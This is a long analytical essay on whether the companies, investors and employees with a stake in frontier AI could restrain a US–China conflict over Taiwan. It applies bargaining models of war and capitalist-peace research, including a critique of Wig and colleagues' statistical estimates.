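# Can the Companies and Investors Behind Frontier AI Restrain Conflict Between States?

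## Who has a stake in frontier AI, and what restraining a state would mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the chips, data centres and companies that produce them. Most of the funding is private. In the United States alone, private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), an article on state control over access to frontier models. A war between major powers could destroy much of what this money has bought, or cut it off from suppliers and customers, so the owners of frontier AI might be expected to restrain governments from going to war. This idea follows a long-standing theory, the capitalist peace, which holds that trade, cross-border investment or market economies make war between states less likely. How the theory applies to AI is still largely an open question. *AI Governance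 to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda on catastrophic risk, lists among its unanswered questions what AI companies or the US government could do to reduce the risk of war or sabotage.

### The stakeholders

An economic stakeholder is a developer, supplier, cloud company, lender, shareholder or large customer whose wealth depends on frontier AI. One example is Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and listed its shares on Nasdaq in November 2026. It told prospective investors that it depends on advanced chips from Taiwan and that tension with China could interrupt the supply, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Nvidia dominates the design of such chips, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them. Anthropic also relies on hyperscalers, the companies that run very large cloud data centres, for much of its computing power. It has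 promised to spend at least $110 billion with one of them, Amazon, between May 2026 and April 2036, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

The hyperscalers, in turn, have begun to borrow. *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026) cites a European Central Bank finding that free cash flow turned negative in 2026 at most American hyperscalers, and that debt increasingly fills the gap. This gives lenders a stake too, including PIMCO, the bond manager that bought much of the debt for Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana.

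The owners of AI companies include venture investors such as Andreessen Horowitz, which buy into young companies, and sovereign wealth funds, which invest on behalf of a state. The Qatar Investment Authority, for example, invested in Anthropic in 2025. Employees also have a stake because, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes, AI companies pay much of their compensation in equity. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic's founders and employees together can overrule the trust that helps govern the company. Large customers have a stake too. The bank JPMorgan Chase, for example, was one of more than 50 organisations to which Anthropic gave access to Mythos, a model that is good at finding flaws in software.

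These parties differ in how quickly they can sell or leave, which may matter as much as how much they hold. A shareholder in a listed company can sell within seconds of bad news, but Amazon cannot move a data centre, and an employee cannot sell shares that have not yet vested. Those who cannot get out quickly probably have a stronger reason to lobby a government, while those who can will probably sell and say nothing. The kinds of stakeholder also overlap, so a long list of them may contain few independent interests. For example, Nvidia supplies OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and has guaranteed up to $105 billion of OpenAI's data-centre leases, according to a brokerage note described in NDTV Profit's *AI Stocks Are In Their Deepest Reset Yet*.

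Governments relate to these parties differently in each of the main AI regions. In the United States the companies are private, and the state is their regulator, promoter and customer, so it can hurt a company in more than one role at once. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against an export control on its models, while the Department of War announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other suppliers. The Chinese state directs its companies more than Washington has so far. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* reports that Chinese regulators are weighing a proposal to bar Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from using foreign factories, including TSMC's, to make their advanced chips.

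Gulf states often invest through their own funds, so the investor has no separate government to persuade. But they lack influence in disputes between larger powers. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal counts them among the "middle AI powers" that hope for an advantage in some part of an industry dominated by the United States and China.

### Escalation and restraint

Escalation is a step that makes a dispute between states more violent or harder to stop. Strategists have pictured it as a ladder since the Cold War, a useful comparison even though states can skip rungs.

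Tariffs and export controls are among the mildest forms of conflict between states, and the United States and China are already at that level. In November 2026 the United States introduced additional licensing requirements for advanced AI chips, affecting countries including Malaysia, Singapore and Brazil (International Business Times, *Trump's AI Chip Crackdown Hits Asian Stocks. Nvidia Partner Tumbles Nearly 10%*, 2026). The same month it imposed a new duty on Chinese goods, during a trade truce that runs to 10 January, according to The Business Times' *Nasdaq-100 slides into correction as AI doubts and inflation collide*. Cyberattacks are more serious. Anthropic says in its prospectus that in September 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group manipulated its Claude Code tool to try to break into roughly 30 targets. Contested claims of authority at sea are more serious still, followed by blockade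 and then war.

As a conflict between states escalates, companies face different kinds of losses. Joe Tigay, a portfolio manager, told The Straits Times for *Nvidia fallout hastens global investor exodus from TSMC shares* that export restrictions can lose a chipmaker a buyer, whereas a blockade can stop it from shipping chips that already have buyers. A company's response to export controls is therefore weak evidence of how it would respond to a blockade. Nvidia, for example, can oppose the controls simply because it wants the sales.

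Restraint is a state's not taking an escalatory step that it would otherwise have taken. It is hard to identify mainly because we have to know what the state would otherwise have done. A year without war counts as restraint only if a state would otherwise have started one. American intelligence agencies judge that China's leaders do not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom*. If they are right and 2027 passes without an invasion, TSMC's customers deserve credit only if the economic cost is why China's leaders have no such plan, and nobody outside Beijing can check whether it is.

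### From a loss to a changed decision

People who argue that business will keep the peace tend to treat three separate claims as one: that stakeholders would lose from a war, that they would act to prevent it, and that their action would change what a state does.

The potential loss from a conflict over Taiwan is easy to identify. The island makes more than 90 per cent of the world's leading-edge chips, and Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in January 2026 that a blockade or the destruction of its chipmaking capacity would be "an economic apocalypse".

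Companies with a stake in peace do not automatically act on it. Jacobs's *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical* describes closed-door briefings in which US officials told executives from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm that China was making plans to retake Taiwan. For years the large technology companies mostly left their supply chains where they were. In June 2026 Taiwan's defence ministry counted 79 Chinese warplanes near the island during Computex, the Taipei technology fair. A month earlier, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said his company planned to spend about $150 billion a year in Taiwan. Telegraph India's *China flexes military presence near Taiwan during major global techology event* reports that when asked about security at the fair, he recommended a diversified supply chain, then returned to praising Taiwanese manufacturing.

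Executives may say more in private, but there is another reason to expect inaction. According to Mint's *The Iran war puts a spotlight on Taiwan risk*, investors often treat Taiwan as "too big to fail", reasoning that China would not dare attack soon because the damage would reach the entire global economy. Investors who believe China is already deterred have little reason to spend money or political capital on deterring it further.

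There is at least one good case of lobbying changing a lower-level state policy. Huang's lobbying helped win a reversal of the US ban on chip sales to China in 2025, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026). Heads of government and armed forces make the higher-level decisions. For this reason, *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States could make preventive war less likely, addresses most of its proposals to the government. A preventive war is an attack by a state that expects to be weaker later. The paper does acknowledge that companies currently have the strongest drive and ability to build powerful AI.

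For commercial restraint to work, then, five things have to hold.

1. Stake: the stakeholder would lose more from the escalatory step than it would gain.
2. Preference: it wants the state to refrain, and wants this enough to bear some cost.
3. Influence: it can reach the people who decide, in a form that they take seriously.
4. State decision: those people drop the step because of that influence, against whatever else pulls them towards it.
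5. Time: all of this happens before the state has taken the step.

The probability that the whole chain holds is the product of the probabilities of its five links, each conditional on the ones before it. If the stake is certain and each of the other four links has a probability of 0.8, the chain holds with a probability of 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. These numbers are invented, but the calculation shows why the size of the stake is a poor guide to the likelihood of peace.

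Companies and investors can influence a government without lobbying it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that a bet on the US stock market is now largely a bet on AI, and that no US government would want to sink the market, so a falling index might sway a president. AI itself can also shorten the time available to restrain a state. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, allow that growth driven by AI could promote peace, but they warn that a race would speed the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis.

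### A crisis in the Taiwan Strait

Suppose China announces that it will charge customs duties on goods bound for Taiwan. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) takes this scenario from Eyck Freymann, a fellow at the Hoover Institution, and regards it as a way for Beijing to gain control without an invasion or a blockade. Washington would have to decide whether to send warships to escort merchant vessels. Nvidia, whose Vera Rubin platform relies on 150 supply-chain partners in Taiwan, would want both governments to back off.

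Chinese companies may already lack a stake. If Beijing has moved its AI companies to domestic chip factories before a crisis, Alibaba would have much less to lose from a closure of the Taiwan Strait. Investors who do have a stake may not act to protect it, since the fund managers who fear war most could sell their TSMC shares on the first day and then have no reason to press for peace. A milder sell-off happened in late 2026, when foreign ownership of TSMC fell to around 68 per cent, the lowest since 2005, amid export curbs and tension with China. The shares were still up about 50 per cent on the year because of local buyers and a state stabilisation fund, so the price gave little sign of foreign investors' concern.

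Chief executives with a great deal to lose from war can also favor policies that risk it. One wants Washington to give in over the duties, but another wants the escorts because she thinks that only firmness will keep the strait open.

Even if Nvidia presses for calm, any one of three things could stop it from restraining the United States. Members of Congress who suspect the company of being too close to China may discount what it tells them. The president may listen and agree about the cost but send the ships anyway because he has promised to. Or two vessels may collide on the second night, killing sailors before anyone in the White House has returned the company's call.

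If the companies and investors did restrain Washington, American ships would stay in port while Beijing collected its duties. The Council on Foreign Relations article argues that China's interest in unification long predates the AI boom and doesn't depend on any economic benefit from the island. In that case, American restraint would make China's next step easier. Ferguson's paper raises a worse possibility, that the same stake that makes Washington cautious could embolden Beijing. The United States and Taiwan have long hinted that TSMC's factories would not survive a Chinese takeover. Ferguson thinks this threat loses credibility once American AI companies owe their lead in computing power to those factories.

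Taiwanese believers in a "silicon shield" reply that China would wreck its own economic future by attacking. They may be right, but their claim is about China's stakes and decisions, so evidence about American investors cannot establish it.

### Markets and states

The companies at the start of this chain have unusual influence. Segal calls the frontier laboratories indispensable partners for states and geopolitical actors in their own right. He notes that Washington spent roughly $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while American private investment was more than $109 billion in 2024. The laboratories understand their models better than regulators do, and they could cut off a weaker state's access in a dispute. But Segal also describes how the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a quarrel over surveillance and autonomous weapons, while US forces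 were using Claude in operations in Iran.

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, has asked whether markets will continue to discipline the state or the state will discipline markets. *The Third Artificial Intelligence*, published in the newsletter asimovaddendum, answers that Western investors still discipline governments through the price of public debt and the threat of capital flight. In China, it says, Xi Jinping has at least partly brought founders and property magnates under control.

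Events in November 2026 supported both sides of that dispute. Huang resigned from Nvidia after admitting to an affair; the woman was a suspected Chinese spy. Technology shares fell steeply. President Trump then pressed Nvidia's board to take Huang back, and it did so days after refusing. Trump said that the market's fall had "probably" influenced his thinking, according to WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO just days after rejecting*. On the day of the reinstatement, however, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed to its trade blacklist. Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company and Nvidia customer under criminal investigation over possible export-control violations. The market's fall probably helped Huang return, but it did not prevent a further export restriction.

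Zhang (2026), in *Nvidia CEO’s exit highlights mounting politicization of US tech*, reports that Chinese experts who spoke to the state-run Global Times saw Huang's resignation as a sign that Washington was eroding corporate independence. The complaint seems inconsistent with Beijing's own plans for Huawei and Alibaba, but American companies have made similar ones. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its stance on AI safety could bring political backlash and disproportionate regulation, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. A company that fears punishment for its views on its own product also has reason to be careful about expressing views on war.

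## How commercial stakes could hold back a war

Supporters of the capitalist peace think commerce makes war less likely, but they disagree about why. In *The Capitalist Peace*, Gartzke (2007) expects fewer military disputes where economies are developed, markets are free and states have similar interests. He argues that these conditions also account for the peace that other scholars credit to democracy. Four explanations recur in this literature: states that trade lose more from war, industrial states gain less from conquest, governments can use markets to show resolve without fighting, and people who would lose money lobby against war. These explanations need separate treatment because AI may fit one but not another.

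### What war costs and what conquest gains

The oldest explanation is that war interrupts profitable exchange. Immanuel Kant argued in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that the "spirit of commerce" cannot coexist with war and would eventually influence every country. Norman Angell, a British writer, argued in 1909 that trade had tied modern economies together so closely that war was no longer profitable. In economics, the opportunity cost of war is what a state gives up by fighting. If a blockade of Taiwan stopped Nvidia from receiving chips, the company's lost sales would be part of that cost.

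In 1748, Montesquieu made a similar argument about investors. He thought that because a rich trader's wealth could leave the country without a trace, rulers had to govern more wisely to keep it. Unlike data centres, shares in Nvidia are wealth of this kind.

Chatagnier and Castelli (2016), in *A Modern Peace?*, build on the Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter's 1919 argument about what a state could gain from war. An industrial society grows richer by making better use of what it has, rather than by taking land as a farming society does. War therefore involves what they call an investment-war trade-off, in which money a government spends on fighting can't go to innovation and growth. Political leaders lose too, since a richer society would pay more tax. This argument doesn't depend on who owns the factories, so it can cover China's state-led economy, which is hard to explain with theories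 about private property.

The argument depends on invaders being unable to take over what makes an industrial economy rich. Chatagnier and Castelli think that factories and machinery have become harder to loot and reuse. A chip factory that kept running under new owners would be an exception, and a valuable prize. Governments also want territory for reasons that have little to do with growth. Following Schumpeter, Chatagnier and Castelli treat imperial ideology as a leftover from an older economy that can still cause wars. This is a large exception, because they blame that ideology for the Second World War.

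### A bargain that both sides prefer to war

The prospect of heavy losses cannot explain peace by itself, because every war brings losses and states still fight. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) starts from the puzzle of why two governments that know a war will waste lives and money don't agree on a settlement in advance.

In his model, states A and B dispute something worth 1 in total, such as a territory. A would win a war with probability p, and the winner would take everything. Fighting would reduce A's payoff by c_A and B's by c_B. A therefore expects p − c_A from fighting, and B expects 1 − p − c_B.

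Suppose instead that they divide the territory, with A receiving a share x and B receiving 1 − x. A prefers this to war if x is greater than p − c_A. B prefers it if 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − c_B, or equivalently if x is less than p + c_B. Both sides therefore prefer any settlement between p − c_A and p + c_B to war. This set of settlements is the bargaining range, and its width is c_A + c_B, the combined cost of the war.

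In Fearon's example, two people can either split $100 or pay $20 each to fight over it, with an even chance of winning everything. Each expects $30 from the fight, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

The result holds only if leaders don't prefer a gamble to a certain share of the same average value, and if they can divide whatever is in dispute. Fearon thinks both conditions usually hold, since states can pay each other or link one issue to another. But he accepts that domestic politics can rule out a compromise that is possible in principle. Sovereignty over Taiwan may be such a dispute.

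Companies and investors enter the model through the cost of war. Let t be a country's commercial loss from a war, measured on the same scale as the disputed territory, and let w be the weight its leader gives this loss. If w is 0, the leader ignores the loss, and if w is 1, the leader counts it in full. Each side's cost of war then becomes c + w·t.

Suppose the two sides are equally strong, so that p = 0.5, and war costs each of them 0.05 before any commercial loss. The bargaining range then runs from 0.45 to 0.55. If war also causes a commercial loss of 0.2 on each side, and both leaders count half of it, each side's cost rises to 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15 and the range widens to between 0.35 and 0.65.

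| Case | Weight w for A | Weight w for B | Least A would accept | Most B would concede |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No commercial loss | – | – | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Both leaders count half the loss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Neither leader counts the loss | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Only A's leader counts the loss | 0.5 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.55 |

A large commercial stake restrains leaders only if the companies have influence over them. If both leaders ignore the companies' loss, the range shrinks back to between 0.45 and 0.55, and quadrupling that loss would not change it.

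Fearon measures the costs of war relative to the value of what a state could win, so the same loss in dollars is smaller on this scale when a government wants the territory more. If Beijing valued Taiwan four times as highly as in this example, a Chinese commercial loss of 0.2 would fall to 0.05. We therefore can't tell much about deterrence from an estimate of a war's cost in dollars until we compare it with what the leader hopes to gain.

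### Lobbying and whose losses count

People who would lose from a war can raise w by lobbying against it. Fearon leaves this out of his model, which treats each state as a single decision-maker. He mentions a separate explanation for war, in which leaders enjoy the benefits while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses, and he considers it very important in practice. An investor who loses a fortune in a war the president wanted is in much the same position as those citizens.

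Schumpeter expected industry to solve this problem by creating a new elite that would fight the old rulers for a share of control over the state. The political scientist Etel Solingen offers a later version of this argument, which *Investing in the Peace* (Gartzke, Li and Boehmer, 2001) summarises. She argues that domestic coalitions with international interests can form bonds with similar groups in neighbouring countries. By working together, these coalitions can strengthen their positions at home, and their governments' preferences move closer together.

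Gartzke and colleagues also describe a less encouraging argument by Paul Papayoanou. In a state content with the existing order, businesses support only conflicts that protect their interests. Such a state may struggle to stand up to an ambitious rival it trades with, and the rival can exploit this by threatening to cut off trade.

Papayoanou's argument matches the last row of the table. When only A's leader counts the commercial loss, the range of settlements grows from 0.45–0.55 to 0.35–0.55, and all the new settlements are worse for A than the old ones. American AI companies might have this effect if they could influence Washington while Chinese AI companies lacked similar influence in Beijing.

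### A rival that knows you fear losses

Gartzke and colleagues think this problem undermines the whole argument from the costs of war. In their example, A and B dispute $100, and each has an even chance of winning a war over it. War would cost A $20 and B anything from $0 to $40, but only B knows its own figure. A makes a single offer, and B either accepts it or goes to war.

Gartzke and colleagues argue that if each side gains $10 from trade that a war would end, A will offer B $10 less, because the trade makes up the difference. A gets a better deal, but B is just as likely to fight as before.

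Polachek and Xiang (2008), in *How Opportunity Costs Decrease the Probability of War in an Incomplete Information Game*, found a mistake in this reasoning. A would lose its own $10 from trade if B refused, so A has a reason to offer more. In their corrected calculation, A offers $40 with or without trade. Without trade, B expects $50 from fighting minus its war costs, so it refuses the $40 if those costs are below $10, which happens 25 per cent of the time. With trade, accepting is worth $50 to B, so B accepts whatever its war costs are, and the risk of war falls to zero.

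They also give a general formula. If the war costs on each side can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and b_A and b_B are what A and B gain from trade, then

Pr(war) = (1 − c_A − b_A − b_B) / 2,

until the probability reaches zero. Trade makes war less likely even if only B profits from it. In that case A does reduce its offer, but only by half of B's gain, and B keeps the other half as a reason to accept.

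The objection is partly right. A rival that knows a country fears losses will demand more from it, but war still becomes less likely. A country whose companies fear war may keep the peace by making concessions, as the United States would if it kept its ships in port while Beijing collected duties on Taiwan's trade. Trade lowers the risk of war only if leaders care about it. The formula can include this by replacing each b with w·b, where w is the weight that a country's leaders give to the trade. If both weights are zero, the risk is the same as if the two countries had never traded.

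Even Gartzke and colleagues accept that commercial losses can prevent some conflicts directly. If a state would lose more from war than it could hope to win, it will give in. But they expect this mainly in minor disputes, because trade is seldom worth as much as what is at stake in a major one. On this view, AI investment would be more likely to prevent a clash over an uninhabited reef than a war over Taiwan.

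### Bluffing

A wider bargaining range doesn't show either government where the other's limit lies. Fearon points out that each government knows more than its rivals about its own strength and willingness to fight, and can gain by exaggerating both. In July 1914 the German foreign secretary predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but the warning had little effect on what German leaders believed.

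Commercial stakes may even add to this uncertainty. A foreign government can estimate American AI companies' losses from their accounts and share prices, but it has to guess how much the president cares about those losses.

Suppose again that A and B are equally strong and that each would lose 0.05 in a war, before any commercial losses. B's companies would lose a further 0.2. A's leader ignores commercial losses and doesn't know how much weight, w, B's leader gives them, so A's leader considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The most B would concede is then between 0.55 and 0.75. A's best choice is to demand 0.60, which B's leader will refuse if w is below 0.25, so there is a one-in-four chance of war. If B had no commercial stake, A would demand 0.55 and B would accept.

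In this example, B's large stake causes the danger because it tempts A to gamble that B's leader will back down. The danger disappears if A also stands to lose 0.2 and A's leader counts half of that loss. A's best demand is then 0.55 again, which B accepts. The numbers are invented, but the example gives a reason to worry about a country whose AI companies have a lot to lose and uncertain political influence, especially if its rival has little to lose.

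### Signals through markets

According to Gartzke and colleagues, commerce promotes peace mainly by helping governments prove that they aren't bluffing. A government that would never fight can make the same threats as one that would. But if a government damages trade or investment that it values, it shows that it cares more about the dispute than about the money, which a bluffing government would rather keep. The rival learns from this without a war and can make a better offer. Capital markets suit this purpose because investors are so sensitive to political risk that they leave or demand higher returns when a crisis begins.

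Gartzke and colleagues illustrate the idea with the Agadir crisis of 1911. France had sent troops to Fez in Morocco, and Germany demanded compensation. After negotiations broke down in July, France and Britain began to withdraw funds from German banks. By September Germany had a financial crisis that threatened its currency, and in November it recognised Morocco as a French protectorate.

Their other example is the Suez crisis of 1956. Britain and France attacked Egypt on 31 October, after Egypt nationalised the canal. On 5 November the American government began to sell pounds, and it told Britain that it would keep selling them and block British access to International Monetary Fund reserves unless Britain withdrew. Britain ordered a ceasefire the next day. Gartzke and colleagues suggest that the financial pressure let Washington show its resolve without using force.

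But a simpler explanation fits both cases, which is that Germany and Britain gave in to end their financial trouble. They might have done so even if they had learned nothing new about their opponents' resolve. Suez is also poor evidence that investors restrain governments, because the American government sold the pounds, and did so after the fighting had started. A modern equivalent would be Washington cutting off an opponent's access to American cloud services. The cloud companies would carry out the government's policy and bear part of its cost.

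Gartzke and colleagues say that for market signals to work, a government must be able to interrupt the commerce, and both sides should benefit from it. They compare a government that harms only itself to a man who proves his resolve by cutting off his own limb, which leaves him in a worse position to bargain.

Lobbying also conflicts with signalling. A signal works only if the leader feels the commercial loss and accepts it anyway. If companies persuade the government never to accept such losses, it can no longer send the signal. In November 2026, for example, President Trump pressed Nvidia to take back Jensen Huang after technology shares fell. A foreign government might conclude, rightly or wrongly, that he would also avoid a market crash over Taiwan, and so have less reason to take an American threat seriously.

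### Why expected trade matters more than present trade

So far t has stood for the loss of existing commerce. The political scientist Dale Copeland argues in *Economic Interdependence and War* that trade discourages war only if a state expects to keep benefiting from it. If a government expects its rival to cut off trade soon, it has little trade to lose by fighting, however much the two countries trade today.

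In the model, we can let t be the trade that a country expects to keep if it stays at peace, which was 0.2 in the earlier example. If both governments expect only a quarter of that trade to survive in peacetime, t falls to 0.05, even though this year's trade figures might be the same in both cases. With w still at 0.5, the bargaining range then shrinks from 0.35–0.65 to 0.425–0.575.

Being cut off can also make a state weaker in the long run, which gives it a reason to fight sooner. The stronger side could promise not to exploit its future advantage, but the weaker side may not believe the promise. Powell (2006) finds that this commitment problem can make bargaining fail when shifts in power are large and rapid.

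Precautions against war can weaken the commercial reasons for peace. If the United States tightens its export controls on chips, China has less American technology to lose. Beijing's proposed switch to domestic chip factories would have a similar effect. The political scientist James Morrow, whose work Gartzke and colleagues discuss, points out that companies also trade less where they expect conflict. Commercial stakes may therefore be smallest between the countries most at risk of war.

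Expected profits could also favour peace. The valuations of AI companies depend heavily on profits investors expect in later years. A country that earns little from AI now but expects to earn a great deal has a reason to avoid a war that would spoil its prospects. This reason holds only as long as its government believes foreign suppliers and customers will still deal with it.

### When the theory predicts peace

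The case for peace is strongest when all of the following conditions hold. Each can be checked against what is known about AI.

1. War would destroy or cut off a great deal of wealth, relative to what the government hopes to win. For AI, this means comparing the likely losses with the value that leaders place on the disputed territory or advantage.
2. Leaders on both sides care about those losses. It would be good evidence if a government gave up an escalatory step, at some political cost to itself, because its AI companies or their investors stood to lose. Without this condition, neither commercial losses nor market signals restrain anyone.
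3. Each government has a fair idea of how much the other's leader cares. Share prices and company accounts show the size of the losses, but this condition requires evidence about past decisions.
4. Both governments expect the commerce to continue if they stay at peace. Tighter export controls and separate national supply chains count against this.
5. An invader could not keep the wealth that it captured. For a chip factory or data centre, the test is whether it would go on working for a new owner without its old staff, suppliers and customers.
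6. Both governments can interrupt the commerce without going to war, and both would suffer if they did. If one side could cut the other off at little cost to itself, doing so would prove little about its resolve.
7. A settlement reached now would still suit both sides later. This becomes harder if either of them expects AI to change the balance of power quickly.

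## What the record of business and war shows

Companies have encouraged wars as well as opposed them. Through the First Opium War of 1839–42, Britain forced China to open several ports to foreign trade and hold its tariffs at 5 per cent, which suited British merchants. Many early twentieth-century writers thought such wars were more typical of capitalism than the peace Kant and Angell had hoped for. Anyone who expects AI investors to restrain states has to explain why those investors would behave differently from the merchants.

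### Business as a cause of war

In *Imperialism* (1902), the British writer J. A. Hobson argued that investors who could not find good returns at home pushed their governments to seize territory abroad. Lenin extended the argument during the First World War. He thought that banks and cartels had come to dominate the rich economies and needed foreign outlets for their capital. Once the great powers had divided up the world, each could expand only at another's expense. On this view, a general war comes from the same investors on whom the capitalist peace relies.

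Arms manufacturers faced a different accusation. *Merchants of Death* (1934), by H. C. Engelbrecht and F. C. Hanighen, described an industry that sold weapons to almost anyone who would pay. Such a company earns money as long as orders keep coming, even if its government conquers no markets or loses the war.

These theories influenced politics. Tooze recalls in *Capitalist Peace or Capitalist War?* that after the Second World War the US government tried the leaders of the German industrial companies Krupp and IG Farben for conspiring to launch an aggressive war. The judges convicted many of them of plunder or of using slave labour, but none of planning the war. It is usually much easier to show that a company profited from a war than that it caused one.

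The evidence is clearer in some smaller conflicts. Krupp had built a large railway in Venezuela, and after a civil war the country's new government refused to pay its foreign debts. German and British warships blockaded the coast in 1902–03. Under the settlement, Venezuelan customs duties went towards the debts, and creditors from the blockading countries got preferential treatment. Venezuela was weak and far away, so the creditors risked very little by escalating.

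### Who keeps a government in power

*Cui Bono?* (Wig, Dahlum and colleagues, 2020) combines the imperialist theory and the capitalist peace in a single rule. Business elites support a war if they expect to gain more from it than they lose, and try to prevent it if they expect to lose more. Gains are likely to be largest where the target has a closed market or valuable natural resources, and losses where companies already trade with the target or have investments there.

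These preferences affect policy only if the government depends on the people who hold them. Wig and colleagues call a group a support group if losing its backing would make a regime substantially more likely to fall. Such a group can withhold loans or taxes, support an opponent at the next election, or pay for a coup.

Earlier studies mostly measured business influence by trade volumes or the size of the financial sector. Wig and colleagues instead used the Varieties of Democracy dataset, for which experts on each country chose, from a list of 14, the groups that kept its government in power. The list included the military, party elites, industrial workers and business elites, meaning the owners, managers and major investors of large enterprises. Wig and colleagues counted a regime as business-backed if at least half of the experts chose business elites. The data cover about 200 countries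 and colonies from 1789 to 2018. The *European Journal of International Relations* published a version of the study in 2025, but the estimates below come from the 2020 working paper.

For every ordered pair of countries in every year, Wig and colleagues recorded whether the first started a militarised dispute with the second, meaning a threat, display or use of force. They counted only disputes in which someone died, which occur in fewer than 2 of every 1,000 observations. The main regression covers about a million observations and controls for wealth, population, military capability, distance and democracy, among other things.

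Wig and colleagues estimate that a business-backed regime has a yearly risk of 0.0026 of starting a deadly dispute with any one target that lacks business backing, compared with 0.0015 for other regimes. With 50 such targets, a business-backed regime would have a 13 per cent chance of starting at least one dispute in a year, compared with 7 per cent for another regime. The pattern reverses when the target is also business-backed, with a business-backed regime's risk falling below 0.001, about half that of other regimes.

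The published coefficients imply a much smaller reduction in disputes between business-backed regimes than this. Business backing in the initiating country has a coefficient of 0.413, and backing in both countries adds a further −0.462. For a business-backed regime facing a business-backed target, the sum is −0.049, which makes it only about 5 per cent less likely to start a dispute than another regime would be (e^−0.049 ≈ 0.95). Wig and colleagues seem to have got their larger figure by changing the −0.462 term but not the 0.413 term.

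The table shows the same calculation for several of their regressions. It gives the odds that a business-backed regime starts a deadly dispute, divided by the odds for a regime without business backing that faces the same kind of target. A value of 1 means the odds are equal.

| Pairs compared | Target not business-backed | Target business-backed |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 1.51 | 0.95 |
| Above-median trade | 1.54 | 1.01 |
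| Below-median trade | 1.19 | 0.70 |
| Both major powers | 2.62 | 1.10 |
| Same pair at different times | 0.95 | 0.59 |

The comparison across countries supports the imperialists, but the last row contains the best evidence for a capitalist peace. It compares each pair of countries only with itself in other years, which removes the effect of anything that stays the same, such as geography or an old grievance. When the target was business-backed, business backing in the initiating country cut the odds of a dispute by about 40 per cent. However, this test also removes any sign that business-backed regimes are generally more aggressive, and it discards more than 90 per cent of the observations, because most pairs never fought or never changed.

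The results from Wig and colleagues give little reason to think that mutual trade is what restrains business-backed governments. The coefficient for shared business backing is −0.426 in high-trade pairs and −0.526 in low-trade pairs, although the low-trade estimate is so imprecise that it could be zero. Wig and colleagues nevertheless say that business-backed regimes keep the peace with each other mainly where trade is high. Business-backed regimes were also more aggressive towards other regimes where trade was high, although Wig and colleagues claim the reverse in their introduction.

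Stricter definitions of business backing weaken the case for peace further. When Wig and colleagues required all the experts to agree that a regime had business backing, or counted only regimes for which business was the most important group, business-backed regimes were still more aggressive, but the link between shared business backing and peace was no longer statistically significant. They also acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. Governments that relied on industrial workers looked more peaceful than those backed by business, with less than half the odds of starting a deadly dispute, perhaps because many of the people killed in modern wars are workers.

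### Trade, open finance and contracts

Studies of whole economies are more encouraging, but they disagree about which part of capitalism promotes peace. In *The Capitalist Peace*, Gartzke found that countries that let money cross their borders freely had fewer disputes with each other. Once he took this openness into account, democracy no longer made a clear difference. The result fits his view that markets help governments to show resolve. It doesn't show that investors persuaded any government not to go to war, and the link may exist because countries that feel safe are more willing to open their markets.

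*Capitalism and Peace*, by Mousseau, Orsun and colleagues, attributes peace to ordinary contracts. In some economies people get goods, jobs and security mainly by contracting with strangers, while in others they rely on relatives, patrons or political parties. People who depend on strangers need a state that enforces contracts fairly, and they benefit when others in the market, including foreigners, are prosperous.

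Mousseau and colleagues measure this with life insurance. A customer pays for years, and the company pays out only after the customer is dead. By then the customer can't take their business elsewhere if the company breaks its promise, so a country where people buy a lot of life insurance must have courts they trust.

They then looked at international crises between 1961 and 2001. Once they included the insurance measure, neither democracy nor free markets had a significant effect on peace, which counts against Gartzke's explanation. Mousseau had earlier found that no two countries with this kind of economy had fought a deadly conflict in the modern era. Allan Dafoe, a critic of that work, replied that democracies also have a perfect record if democracy is defined strictly enough. Many of the countries with this kind of economy were also American allies during the Cold War and had other reasons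 not to fight each other.

If Mousseau and colleagues are right, peace depends on how millions of households earn and insure their incomes, so a few very rich investors would contribute little to it.

The political scientist Katherine Barbieri studied pairs of countries between 1870 and 1938 and concluded that those with extensive trade ties were more likely to have militarised disputes. The result depends partly on how she measured dependence. She divided the trade between two countries by each one's total trade, while studies that link trade to peace usually divide it by the size of each economy. A poor country that exports very little, all of it to one neighbour, looks highly dependent by her measure but hardly dependent at all by the other.

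War doesn't always end trade either. Mariya Grinberg finds that governments at war decide product by product what to trade with the enemy. They tend to keep trading goods that the enemy would be slow to turn into military strength, and goods that their own economy cannot do without. The commercial loss that might deter a government is therefore smaller than its total trade with the rival. It includes only the trade that either side would stop, plus whatever the fighting destroys.

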